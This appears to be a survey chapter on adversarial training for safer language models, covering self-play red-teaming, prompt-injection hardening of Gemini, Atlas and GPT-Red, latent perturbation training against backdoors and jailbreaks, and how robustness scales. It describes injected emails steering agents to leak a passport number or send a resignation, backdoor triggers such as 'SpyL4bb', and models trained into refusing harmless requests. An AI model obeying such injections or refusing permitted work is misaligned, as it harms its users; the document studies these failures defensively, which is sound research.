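In MART, the attacker and defender stay fixed while they collect data for the next round. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed this delay in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. Their method, Self-RedTeam, trains a single model as both attacker and defender and updates it after every batch of games, so each role always faces a recent version of the other.

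Each game starts with a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless. As the attacker, the model reasons privately and then rewrites the request, aiming to make a harmful one harder to recognise or a harmless one look suspicious without changing its meaning. As the defender, the model sees only the rewritten prompt and replies. A separate model, WildGuard, then judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.

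The defender earns one reward for a harmless reply and another for refusing or answering as appropriate. It loses the same amount for each part it fails. The attacker's rewards are the reverse. If each part is worth one point, the totals are as follows.

| Prompt | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
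| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

A defender that refused everything would therefore lose points on harmless requests. The attacker also receives a reward if the rewritten prompt keeps the original's intent, and a penalty if a harmful request becomes harmless or the reverse. Both roles earn a small reward for keeping their private reasoning separate from their answer.

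Training the two roles pushes the same parameters in opposite directions, so Liu and colleagues normalise the advantages separately for each role. They found this critical for one model to learn both roles.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified game:

$$\min_{\text{attacker}}\;\max_{\text{defender}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[r(\text{prompt},\text{reply})]$$

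The reward $r$ is −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal, and up to 1 for a reply that is both safe and useful. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. By the theorem, the defender at a Nash equilibrium replies safely to every possible prompt.

To prove this, suppose the defender would reply unsafely to one prompt. The attacker could then send that prompt every time and hold the average reward to −1. But the defender could raise the average to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the players can't have been at an equilibrium.

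The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes an attacker that can choose any prompt, but the trained attacker rewrites requests it is given, and a KL penalty keeps it close to the original model. "Safe" means only that the reward model scores the reply as safe. The conclusion doesn't guarantee usefulness, since a model that refuses every request would satisfy it.

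The reward used in training also differs from the one in the theorem. Liu and colleagues reinterpret the extra terms as rules of the game, one of which forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, and they argue that the theorem still applies. However, their proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which this rule excludes. The proof would need the extra assumption, which may well be true, that some other defender is safe on every prompt and still answers the harmless ones.

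### Self-play against static attacks

Liu and colleagues compared a defender trained through self-play with one trained on a fixed set of prompts. They also fine-tuned both models on the original model's answers to preserve the quality of their conversation. The first four columns show attack success rates on disguised harmful requests.

| Qwen2.5-14B (%) | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Harmless requests answered | Win rate against GPT-4o |
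|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Fixed prompts | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

The model trained with self-play did better on three of the four attack tests and about as well on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online. It answered slightly fewer harmless requests. Without the extra fine-tuning, self-play lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak further, to 27.2%, but the win rate in conversation fell to 21.0%.

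The comparison probably overstates the value of an adapting attacker. Liu and colleagues report that the fixed set contained plain requests, while half of the self-play prompts were disguised. Some of the advantage may therefore come from practice on disguised requests of any kind. A fairer control would use the same number of disguised requests from an attacker that did not adapt. The training requests and the test also both came from WildJailbreak, although from different parts of it.

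Self-play improved safety in all five models that Liu and colleagues trained. They report in their summary that attack success fell by up to 95%. This matches Llama's result on plain harmful requests, where the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, Llama's rate fell by 68%, from 67.5% to 21.4%. But Llama's win rate in conversation also fell, from 24.7% to 21.4%.

A model can learn to exploit its judge, as in the debate experiments. To test for this, Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and evaluated it with WildGuard. The attack success rate on WildGuardTest fell from 30.3% to 15.6%. This is good evidence that the model hadn't merely learned one judge's quirks, although the two judges could share some mistakes.

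Later methods set up the attacker and defender differently. Anselm Paulus and colleagues introduced AdvGame in late 2025, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* describes it as a game between two separate models that learn from preference pairs. *Learning to Attack and Defend* instead trains both models with GRPO and gives the attacker a head start so that the defender doesn't dominate. *MAGIC* (2026) also trains an attacker and a defender together, and uses Self-RedTeam as a baseline.

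Using separate models for attack and defence takes more memory, but it lets the developer keep the attacker private. Self-RedTeam trains a single model to both write and resist attacks, so a developer who releases that model also releases its skill at writing attacks.

### Agents that read untrusted text

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email or operate a browser. Even if its user is honest, a stranger can put instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Refusal training alone doesn't prevent it, because the injected instruction may be an ordinary one, such as forwarding an email, that would be fine if it came from the user.

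*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested and trained its Gemini models. In one scenario, the user asks Gemini to summarize the latest email, which contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the number or the earlier conversation, so a single injected text has to work across many conversations. A program counts the attack as successful only if Gemini calls the email function with the attacker's address and the private information.

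The researchers used several automated attacks, some of which repeatedly revised an injection based on how close the model came to obeying it. In every scenario, at least one attack on a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences found an injection that worked in more than 70% of test conversations. Another method used a language model to adapt successful injections to new situations, which produced thousands of varied examples. Google DeepMind used these examples mainly as training data for Gemini 2.5.

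Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. They also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, so improving a model's general ability doesn't necessarily make it more robust. They consider adversarial training insufficient by itself and also recommend defences in the software around the model.

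OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning to target the company's browser agent. Before submitting an attack, it can try a draft in a simulator, read the agent's actions and private reasoning, and revise the draft. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the reasoning. In one test, instructions planted in an email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

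OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it found and released it to all Atlas users. It published no success rates from before or after the update. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections.

### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a larger system at OpenAI, in which the attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Training the attacker took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent commercial models. OpenAI then used the resulting attacks in training GPT-5.6.

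GPT-Red may change only text that a real attacker could control, such as one search result, and an attack that breaks this rule earns nothing. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out an instruction injected into that text. The defender earns a reward for ignoring the instruction and finishing the user's task, so an agent that stopped work whenever it saw something suspicious would not earn it. Similarly, Self-RedTeam's defender loses points for refusing harmless requests.

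In a controlled experiment with a smaller GPT-5 model, Wallace and colleagues compared three attackers. The defender improved fastest and became most robust when the attacker learned alongside it. It did less well when trained against a fixed attacker, even one that could test and revise its attacks. This comparison is more direct evidence for co-training than the GPT-5.6 results, because GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many ways besides its training against GPT-Red.

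In a recreation of a 2025 red-teaming competition, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time, and the rate had fallen with each successive model. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition. Resistance to one difficult type of attack that GPT-Red discovered rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI made these measurements itself, and GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and many of the test attacks. But OpenAI reserved the stronger half of one set of attacks for testing, along with some whole types of task. GPT-5.6's robustness on these reserved tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%, which means many of the strongest attacks still worked.

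### Why attackers repeat themselves

An attacker that learns only from its success rate gains nothing by using more than one successful attack. If approach A works 60% of the time against a fixed defender and approach B works 40% of the time, the attacker does best by always using A. This is mode collapse again, and the defender then gets thousands of examples of A and none of B.

Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender and used GPT-4o to sort the attacks into 35 tactics. A single tactic accounted for 86% of them. The attacker kept writing about disinformation campaigns, even when the original request was about something else. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks.

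A diversity reward reduces what the attacker gains by repeating an approach. Suppose the trainer subtracts half of an approach's share of recent attacks from its reward. If the attacker uses A 70% of the time, A's reward is 0.60 − 0.35 and B's is 0.40 − 0.15. Both equal 0.25, so the attacker has no reason to shift further towards A. If the trainer subtracted only a fifth of the share, the penalty would be too small, and the attacker would still do best by always using A.

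Designers also have to decide what counts as a different attack. Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues (2024) rewarded their attacker for prompts that differed from its earlier ones in both wording and meaning. If the reward measured only wording, the attacker could earn it by paraphrasing the same trick. An attacker can also produce novel prompts by writing nonsense, so novelty should be rewarded only when the attack works. Alex Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) addressed part of the problem by first generating many different goals, then rewarding the attacker for finding new ways to reach each one.

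A defender that keeps learning also pushes the attacker to vary its attacks, without an explicit diversity reward. Once the defender has learned to resist attack A, attack B becomes the better choice. If the defender then forgets A, the attacker can go back to it, and the two can cycle. Wallace and colleagues checked for cycling by testing saved versions of their attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers did better against nearly every version, including the early ones, so the attacker hadn't forgotten its old methods.

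In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, an attacker co-trained with a single defender often still settled on a narrow group of attacks. Wallace and colleagues had more success with several defenders that were robust to different attacks, because no single approach worked well on all of them. When they trained an attacker against nine fixed models, attacks that worked on one model often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

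## Why perturb a model's internal representations instead of its prompts?

Finding a prompt that defeats a model can take far more computation than training the model to resist it. To write one attack, R2D2 calculates gradients only five times but runs the model more than 2,500 times. Because tokens are discrete, R2D2 can use the gradient only to pick out promising replacements, and it then has to test hundreds of them.

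The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and these numbers can change by any amount. The gradient shows directly which small change, or perturbation, would help the attack most, so a program can find a strong perturbation in a few steps.

The idea came from work on text classifiers. In 2017, Takeru Miyato and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings that they had shifted in the direction that most increased the loss. FreeLB, which Chen Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2020, made several such shifts and used larger pretrained models. Both groups mainly wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not to resist attackers.

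### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used embedding perturbations to train chatbots to resist jailbreaks. Each example in their continuous adversarial training (CAT) consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $\hat y$ and a safe reply $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The inner step looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the harmful reply more likely:

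$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\Pi_\epsilon\Big[\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $E(x)$ is the list of the prompt's embeddings and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function replaces each component of the gradient with +1 or −1. If any token's perturbation is longer than $\epsilon$, $\Pi_\epsilon$ shortens it to $\epsilon$. The program takes ten of these steps. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token's embedding.

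Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, one token's embedding is (0.6, −0.8), and the gradient of the harmful reply's log-probability there is (2.0, −0.5). With $\alpha=0.08$, the first step gives the perturbation (0.08, −0.08). Its length is 0.113, so if $\epsilon=0.1$, the program shortens it to (0.071, −0.071). The embedding becomes (0.671, −0.871), and the log-probability of the harmful reply rises by about 2.0 × 0.071 + 0.5 × 0.071, or 0.18. If the reply's probability was 10%, it would rise to about 12%. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and every token in the prompt gets its own perturbation, so the combined effect can be much larger.

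The outer step then updates the model's parameters while the perturbation is in place:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta)+\log\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big]$$

The first expectation favours the safe reply over the harmful one. The second is ordinary likelihood training on normal conversations $(x_u, y_u)$, which keeps the model from refusing everything. The harmful reply's term has no lower limit, because each tenfold reduction in that reply's probability, such as from 12% to 1.2%, lowers the loss by another 2.3. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs, beyond which further improvement hardly lowers the loss.

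Another version, called CAPO, needs no normal conversations. It trains the model to make the safe reply more likely relative to the harmful one, until the gap between them exceeds the original model's by a set amount.

CAT and CAPO need 20 passes through the model to compute an attack, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. R2D2's full training run took 299 times as many passes as CAPO's. On the Zephyr model, an attack called PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded 40% of the time after R2D2 and 10% after CAT. None of three attacks succeeded against a small Phi-3 model trained with CAPO. But each test used only 40 harmful requests, and an attack with a true success rate of 7% would fail on all 40 about 5% of the time.

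Xhonneux and colleagues also repeated the CAPO training on Google's Gemma model without perturbations, and the model's robustness didn't improve. This is good evidence that the perturbations caused the gain, since the replies and the loss were otherwise the same.

### Perturbing the hidden layers

A language model processes embeddings through a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers, or activations, for every token. Latent adversarial training perturbs these activations. If $f$ stands for the layers before the perturbation and $g$ for those after it, the attack can take two forms:

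$$\text{untargeted:}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),y\big)\qquad\text{targeted:}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\hat y\big)$$

An untargeted attack makes the desired reply $y$ less likely and can succeed by making the model write nonsense. A targeted attack, such as CAT's, makes a particular bad reply $\hat y$ more likely. In both cases, the model is then trained to give the desired reply despite the perturbation.

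*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) argues that perturbing a model's internal representations during training can correct failures that nobody has found a prompt for. For example, someone who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave whenever a secret phrase appears. A tester is very unlikely to guess the phrase. But the phrase works by changing the model's activations, so the tester might be able to use a gradient search to find a change with a similar effect without knowing the phrase.

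Casper and colleagues compared latent training with training on perturbed inputs, using untargeted perturbations on classifiers with planted backdoors. They measured the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and robustness. For images, the gain from latent training was 68% larger against unfamiliar attacks and against backdoors triggered by a small patch, but only 1.5% larger against backdoors triggered by natural features of a picture. For text, they compared latent training with training on perturbed embeddings, and the differences were about 1%. With some settings, each method made a language model more susceptible to its backdoor.

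Targeted perturbations did much better on backdoors. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) tested five models that wrote harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret phrase. The researchers trained each model to prefer harmless replies, with and without perturbing four of its layers, and never used the phrase in this training. A reward model then scored the safety of replies to prompts containing the phrase, where higher scores meant safer replies.

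| Secret phrase | Before training | Preference training | With latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

The perturbations also greatly weakened the other two backdoors, one of which preference training alone had made stronger. This is the best evidence here that latent training can weaken a failure even when the developer doesn't know which prompt triggers it. But Sheshadri and colleagues knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like, and used examples of harmful text as targets. A backdoor that made a model insert subtle bugs into programs would probably need different targets, which a developer might not think to include.

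To defend against jailbreaks, they combined embedding and latent perturbations with refusal training, which teaches a model to favour refusals over harmful answers. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B.

| Attack | Before training (%) | Refusal training (%) | With perturbations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompts (PAIR) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Supplying the start of the harmful answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
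| Searching for extra tokens (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of harmful answers, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The model scored 61.3% on a general knowledge test, down from 63.9% with refusal training alone. The experiment on Llama-3 had no version with only embedding perturbations, so it doesn't show how much the hidden layers contributed. On Llama-2, adding latent perturbations to embedding perturbations gave the best average robustness, and targeted perturbations did about as well as untargeted ones against some attacks and much better against others.

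The combined method also matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. It used about 36 times fewer GPU hours, which better reflects the practical saving.

Sheshadri and colleagues also used latent perturbations when training models to forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. After retraining on just two of the forgotten texts, models regained on average 75% of their lost test performance if they had been trained without the perturbations, and 60% if they had been trained with them. The perturbations made the knowledge harder to recover but didn't erase it.

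### Why would this help against real prompts?

Replacing a word with an unrelated one usually moves the embedding by much more than 5% or 10% of the embedding's length. Most jailbreak prompts therefore lie well outside the region that CAT covers, so it isn't obvious why CAT helps against them.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation based on a much simpler model. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt. Their simplified transformer receives $N$ examples of a linear relationship between inputs and outputs, then predicts the output for a new input. It first multiplies each input by an embedding matrix. Training perturbs the resulting embeddings by up to $\epsilon$, but the attacker later changes $M$ of the original inputs by up to $\rho$ each. Fu and Wang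 prove that

$$\text{error under attack}\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much the embedding matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. If there are two singular values, both equal to 1, the fraction without the factor in brackets is 1.88 for $\epsilon=0.5$ and 1.00 for $\epsilon=1$, so training with larger perturbations lowers the limit on the error. If the singular values are 2 and 0.5, the fraction for $\epsilon=1$ is about 15, so the guarantee is much weaker when the matrix stretches some directions much more than others.

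The theorem is only a partial explanation. A lower limit on the error doesn't prove that the error falls, and the constant at the end remains however large $\epsilon$ is. The singular values belong to the trained matrix, so they may also change with $\epsilon$. Most importantly, the theorem assumes an attacker who can shift inputs by small amounts. Real attackers have to replace whole tokens, which is why CAT's success is surprising.

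Fu and Wang also added a term to CAT's loss that makes the singular values more equal, and tested the result, ER-CAT, on six models. Vicuna's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary conversation was 37% after CAT and 65% after ER-CAT, while GCG's success rate rose slightly, from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama-2, ER-CAT lowered GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6% and barely changed the win rate. On Llama-3.1, the win rate fell from 46% to 30% without a consistent gain in robustness.

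These results don't show that the singular values matter. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but 0.1 in ER-CAT. That difference alone could explain why some models stayed more useful. They also found that changing the strength of the new term made little difference. A fairer test would be to train with the adversarial weight at 0.1 and without the new term.

### Harder examples and more varied failures

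CAT gives every example in a batch equal weight, so a few requests that still defeat the model have little influence on the average. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, address this with a method called WARDEN. It keeps the same perturbations but gives example $i$, with adversarial loss $L_i$, the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(L_i/c)}{\sum_j\exp(L_j/c)}$$

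Suppose three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3. The fourth example gets 25% of the weight in an ordinary average, 29% with $c=10$, and 71% with $c=1$. The weights for a given $c$ come from a minimax problem in which an opponent can shift weight towards the hardest examples while staying within a fixed KL divergence of equal weights. The best version of WARDEN recalculates $c$ for every batch.

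WARDEN helped most when the original training had left many weaknesses. On Mistral, it reduced CAPO's average attack success rate from 44% to 21% and left general abilities about the same. On Zephyr, it reduced the rate from 23% to 12%, but the model went from answering 97.5% of simple harmless requests to answering 47.5%. Letting the weights on training examples differ too much made Mistral less robust, probably because a few examples then dominated each update. These tests used 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points of a single attack's success rate.

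Weighting can't add kinds of failure that the perturbations never produce. A targeted attack aims at a fixed harmful reply, usually one that complies directly with the request. Real jailbreaks also work through role-play, foreign languages or requests for code. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) therefore searches for several perturbations at once, without a target reply.

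They add a direction $v_k$ to the activations at layer 10 and measure the average change, $c_k$, that it causes at layer 20 across several harmful requests. With 64 directions, the attack maximises

$$\big\|[c_1,\dots,c_{64}]\big\|_*$$

This is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Two changes of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. The attack therefore does best with changes that are large and point in different directions. The directions it found led models to comply directly, play a role, write code or switch languages. The model then trains to refuse harmful requests under all of these perturbations and to answer harmless ones as it did before.

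A jailbreak that disguises requests as programming tasks scored 23 against the original Qwen model on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 100. It scored 19 or 20 after each of four earlier latent methods, and 6 after target-free training. The results for Llama and Mistral were similar. Against a different attack on Llama, two of the earlier methods did slightly better than target-free training.

Chen and colleagues credit the variety of the perturbations. In a separate test on Qwen, the 64 most dissimilar directions from a set of 512 gave the same robustness as the full set, and both did better than a single targeted perturbation. In this test, 64 directions were therefore enough, but showing that the differences between them mattered would also require testing 64 similar ones.

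### Perturbations that match no prompt

The main objection to all these methods is that they may create states no prompt can produce. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so only 32,000 embeddings are possible at each position, and almost every perturbed embedding matches none of them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some perturbed hidden states also match no real input. Training on such states could waste effort on failures that never happen.

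A perturbation could also move a harmful request's activations to where those of harmless requests normally lie. The model might then answer as if the request were harmless, and training it to refuse in that state could teach it to refuse harmless requests too.

Casper and colleagues reply that covering extra states helps because the model should then resist even a prompt that nobody has found, if that prompt produces a state within the range that training covers. As with Mądry's image classifiers, this resistance is guaranteed only if the search finds the worst perturbation. To keep perturbed activations realistic, Casper and colleagues also limit them to the range of values that occurs in the current batch.

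Experiments support perturbing internal representations. In Casper and colleagues' image tests, latent attacks gave a better trade-off than random perturbations of the same size, so the gain didn't come from added noise alone. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between models' resistance to embedding attacks and to GCG, a prompt attack, although the reported p-value implies that they compared only four models.

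However, CAT doesn't always protect models against GCG. When Zhang and colleagues repeated CAT on Llama-2, GCG succeeded 32.5% of the time before and after training. On Mistral, CAT reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 85% to 10%, but GCG still succeeded 32.5% of the time.

There is also evidence that perturbations can be too large. Chen and colleagues made Qwen more robust by raising perturbation strength from 5 to 15. Beyond 15, the perturbed model's answers became less harmful and so less useful as examples of failure. The trained model became slightly less robust and refused harmless requests clearly more often. Chen and colleagues conclude that very strong perturbations push the model outside its normal range. Xhonneux and colleagues found that larger values of $\epsilon$ made Gemma more robust but less useful.

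Perturbations that match no prompt can't explain all the needless refusals, because R2D2 trains on real tokens and refused more harmless requests than CAT did. Some refusals come from how the training requests are phrased. The harmful requests in CAT's training data are mostly commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models, like R2D2's, sometimes refused harmless commands but answered the same requests when they were phrased more politely. Polite phrasing could also get a harmful request past the model.

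The objection is therefore partly right, because the size of the perturbation needs careful tuning, but the approach can still work. A more direct test would be to search for prompts that reproduce each perturbed state, then train one model on the states with a matching prompt and another on equally strong perturbations without one. If both models resisted new jailbreaks equally well, it would matter little whether a prompt could produce the state.

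## Does the robustness hold against new attacks, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training usually makes a model resist the attacks it trained on, whether they alter prompts or internal representations. Once the model is public, people will attack it in other ways and adapt when an attack fails. A reported attack success rate therefore means little unless readers know which attacks the testers used.

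### Three tests of increasing difficulty

The easiest test uses fresh examples of the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on injected instructions from the same data as its training examples, and warned that the results don't show how well the model would generalise to new attacks.

A harder test uses a type of attack absent from training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test made up of jailbreak prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. Half came from an attacker model that had produced none of the training data, so Astra couldn't resist them just by recognising patterns in the training attacker's prompts.

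In the most difficult test, the attacker works against the finished model and adapts to its defences. Fixed lists of attacks can't adapt, and Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that they create a false sense of security. Many published defences looked strong at first, but researchers overcame them by designing attacks for each one.

The US standards agency NIST notes that red-teaming competitions, in which people develop new attacks, are one form of this test. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models with injected instructions, and succeeded at least once against every model.

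### How small failure rates add up

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=1\%$, this is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. Even with $p=0.1\%$, the chance over 100 attempts is about 10%.

Repeated attacks on a model aren't independent, so testers have to measure their effect because they can't calculate it from the success rate of a single attempt. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, and the model always fails in one and never in the others. A single attempt at each scenario succeeds 1% of the time on average, and so do 100 attempts. Most models fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injections succeeded against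 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts to inject instructions into Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

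### Does scale favour the defender?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied how robustness changes as models, attacks and adversarial training grow. They turned models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if adding a few tokens made the model misclassify a text it had previously classified correctly.

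Without adversarial training, larger models were often, but not always, more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack, which uses gradients to choose tokens, succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training had a much more consistent effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computation, because each round required more.

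The researchers then tested whether robustness carried over to attacks that the models hadn't trained on.

| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | BEAST, a weaker attack | Robustness carries over | Robustness carries over |
| Random tokens | GCG | Attack success falls from over 95% to under 75% | Little benefit |
| GCG tokens at the end of the text | GCG tokens 90% of the way through | Slow improvement, or none after a point | Most of the robustness carries over |
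| GCG tokens at the end of the text | GCG tokens at the start | No reliable benefit | No reliable benefit |

Moving the added tokens to the start of the text defeated the training at every model size, although the researchers ran this resource-intensive test with only one random seed. Larger models generalised further from the attacks used in training, but not to every variation.

Howe and colleagues also found that, at every model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation as before to keep a 2% success rate on spam. The attacker therefore gains when both sides double their computation.

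Increasing the model's size shifted this balance towards the defender. If the trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This prediction extrapolates beyond the model sizes studied and assumes that the attacker keeps using the same methods. Training methods that need less compute, such as perturbing internal representations, could also help the defender.

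Canale (2026) used data from this study in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* to estimate that the computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grows as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much adversarial training, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6 times. Pretraining computation grows faster, so adversarial training would take up a shrinking share of the total. But the estimate concerns one attack on small classifiers, and Canale makes no claim about current chatbots.

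Evidence from chat models is less favourable to the defender. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on harmful requests. Larger models took up to 20 times more computation to break, but a similar share of attacks succeeded. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so much of the extra computation probably came from running a bigger model. An attacker with enough computing power would succeed about as often against the larger models as against the smaller ones.

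A model can also spend more computation on each answer, for example by reasoning for longer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that read images as well as text, and found that extra computation helped most when adversarial training had already made the model robust. Less robust models also benefited when the researchers weakened the attack so that the altered inputs looked more like training data. Longer reasoning therefore seems to build on adversarial training more than replace it.

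### How current models hold up

OpenAI's recent models show how much the choice of test matters. The table gives attack success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In a direct attack, the user gives instructions meant to override the developer's. Sol's result on direct attacks comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and the others come from the Astra system card.

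| Attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, by OpenAI's GPT-Red attacker | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Indirect, in OpenAI's GPT-Red tests | 3.77 | 0.21 |
| Indirect, from Gray Swan's competitions, within 15 attempts | 27.0 | 8.5 |

Both models did best against GPT-Red, the attacker that OpenAI uses in training. If Astra's 0.21% failure rate applied independently to each of 15 attempts, about 3% of attackers would succeed, but Gray Swan measured 8.5%. The tests differ in other ways, but we would expect such a gap if part of the robustness were specific to GPT-Red.

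Gray Swan's figures come from 1,810 attacks that people had already written for its competitions, so they measure resistance to outside attacks but not to someone who studies Astra and adapts. OpenAI came closer to testing this by using automated attackers that respond to the model over a whole conversation. The model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of the permitted attempts. This test is useful because GPT-Red itself is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training, and says Astra resisted them better than earlier models did.

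OpenAI credits adversarial training with GPT-Red for much of Astra's resistance to injected instructions. That is plausible, since the controlled experiment with a smaller model supported co-training. But the card doesn't compare Astra with a version that lacked this training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the training. Astra also had additional safeguards switched on in the Gray Swan test, which may have contributed to its results there.

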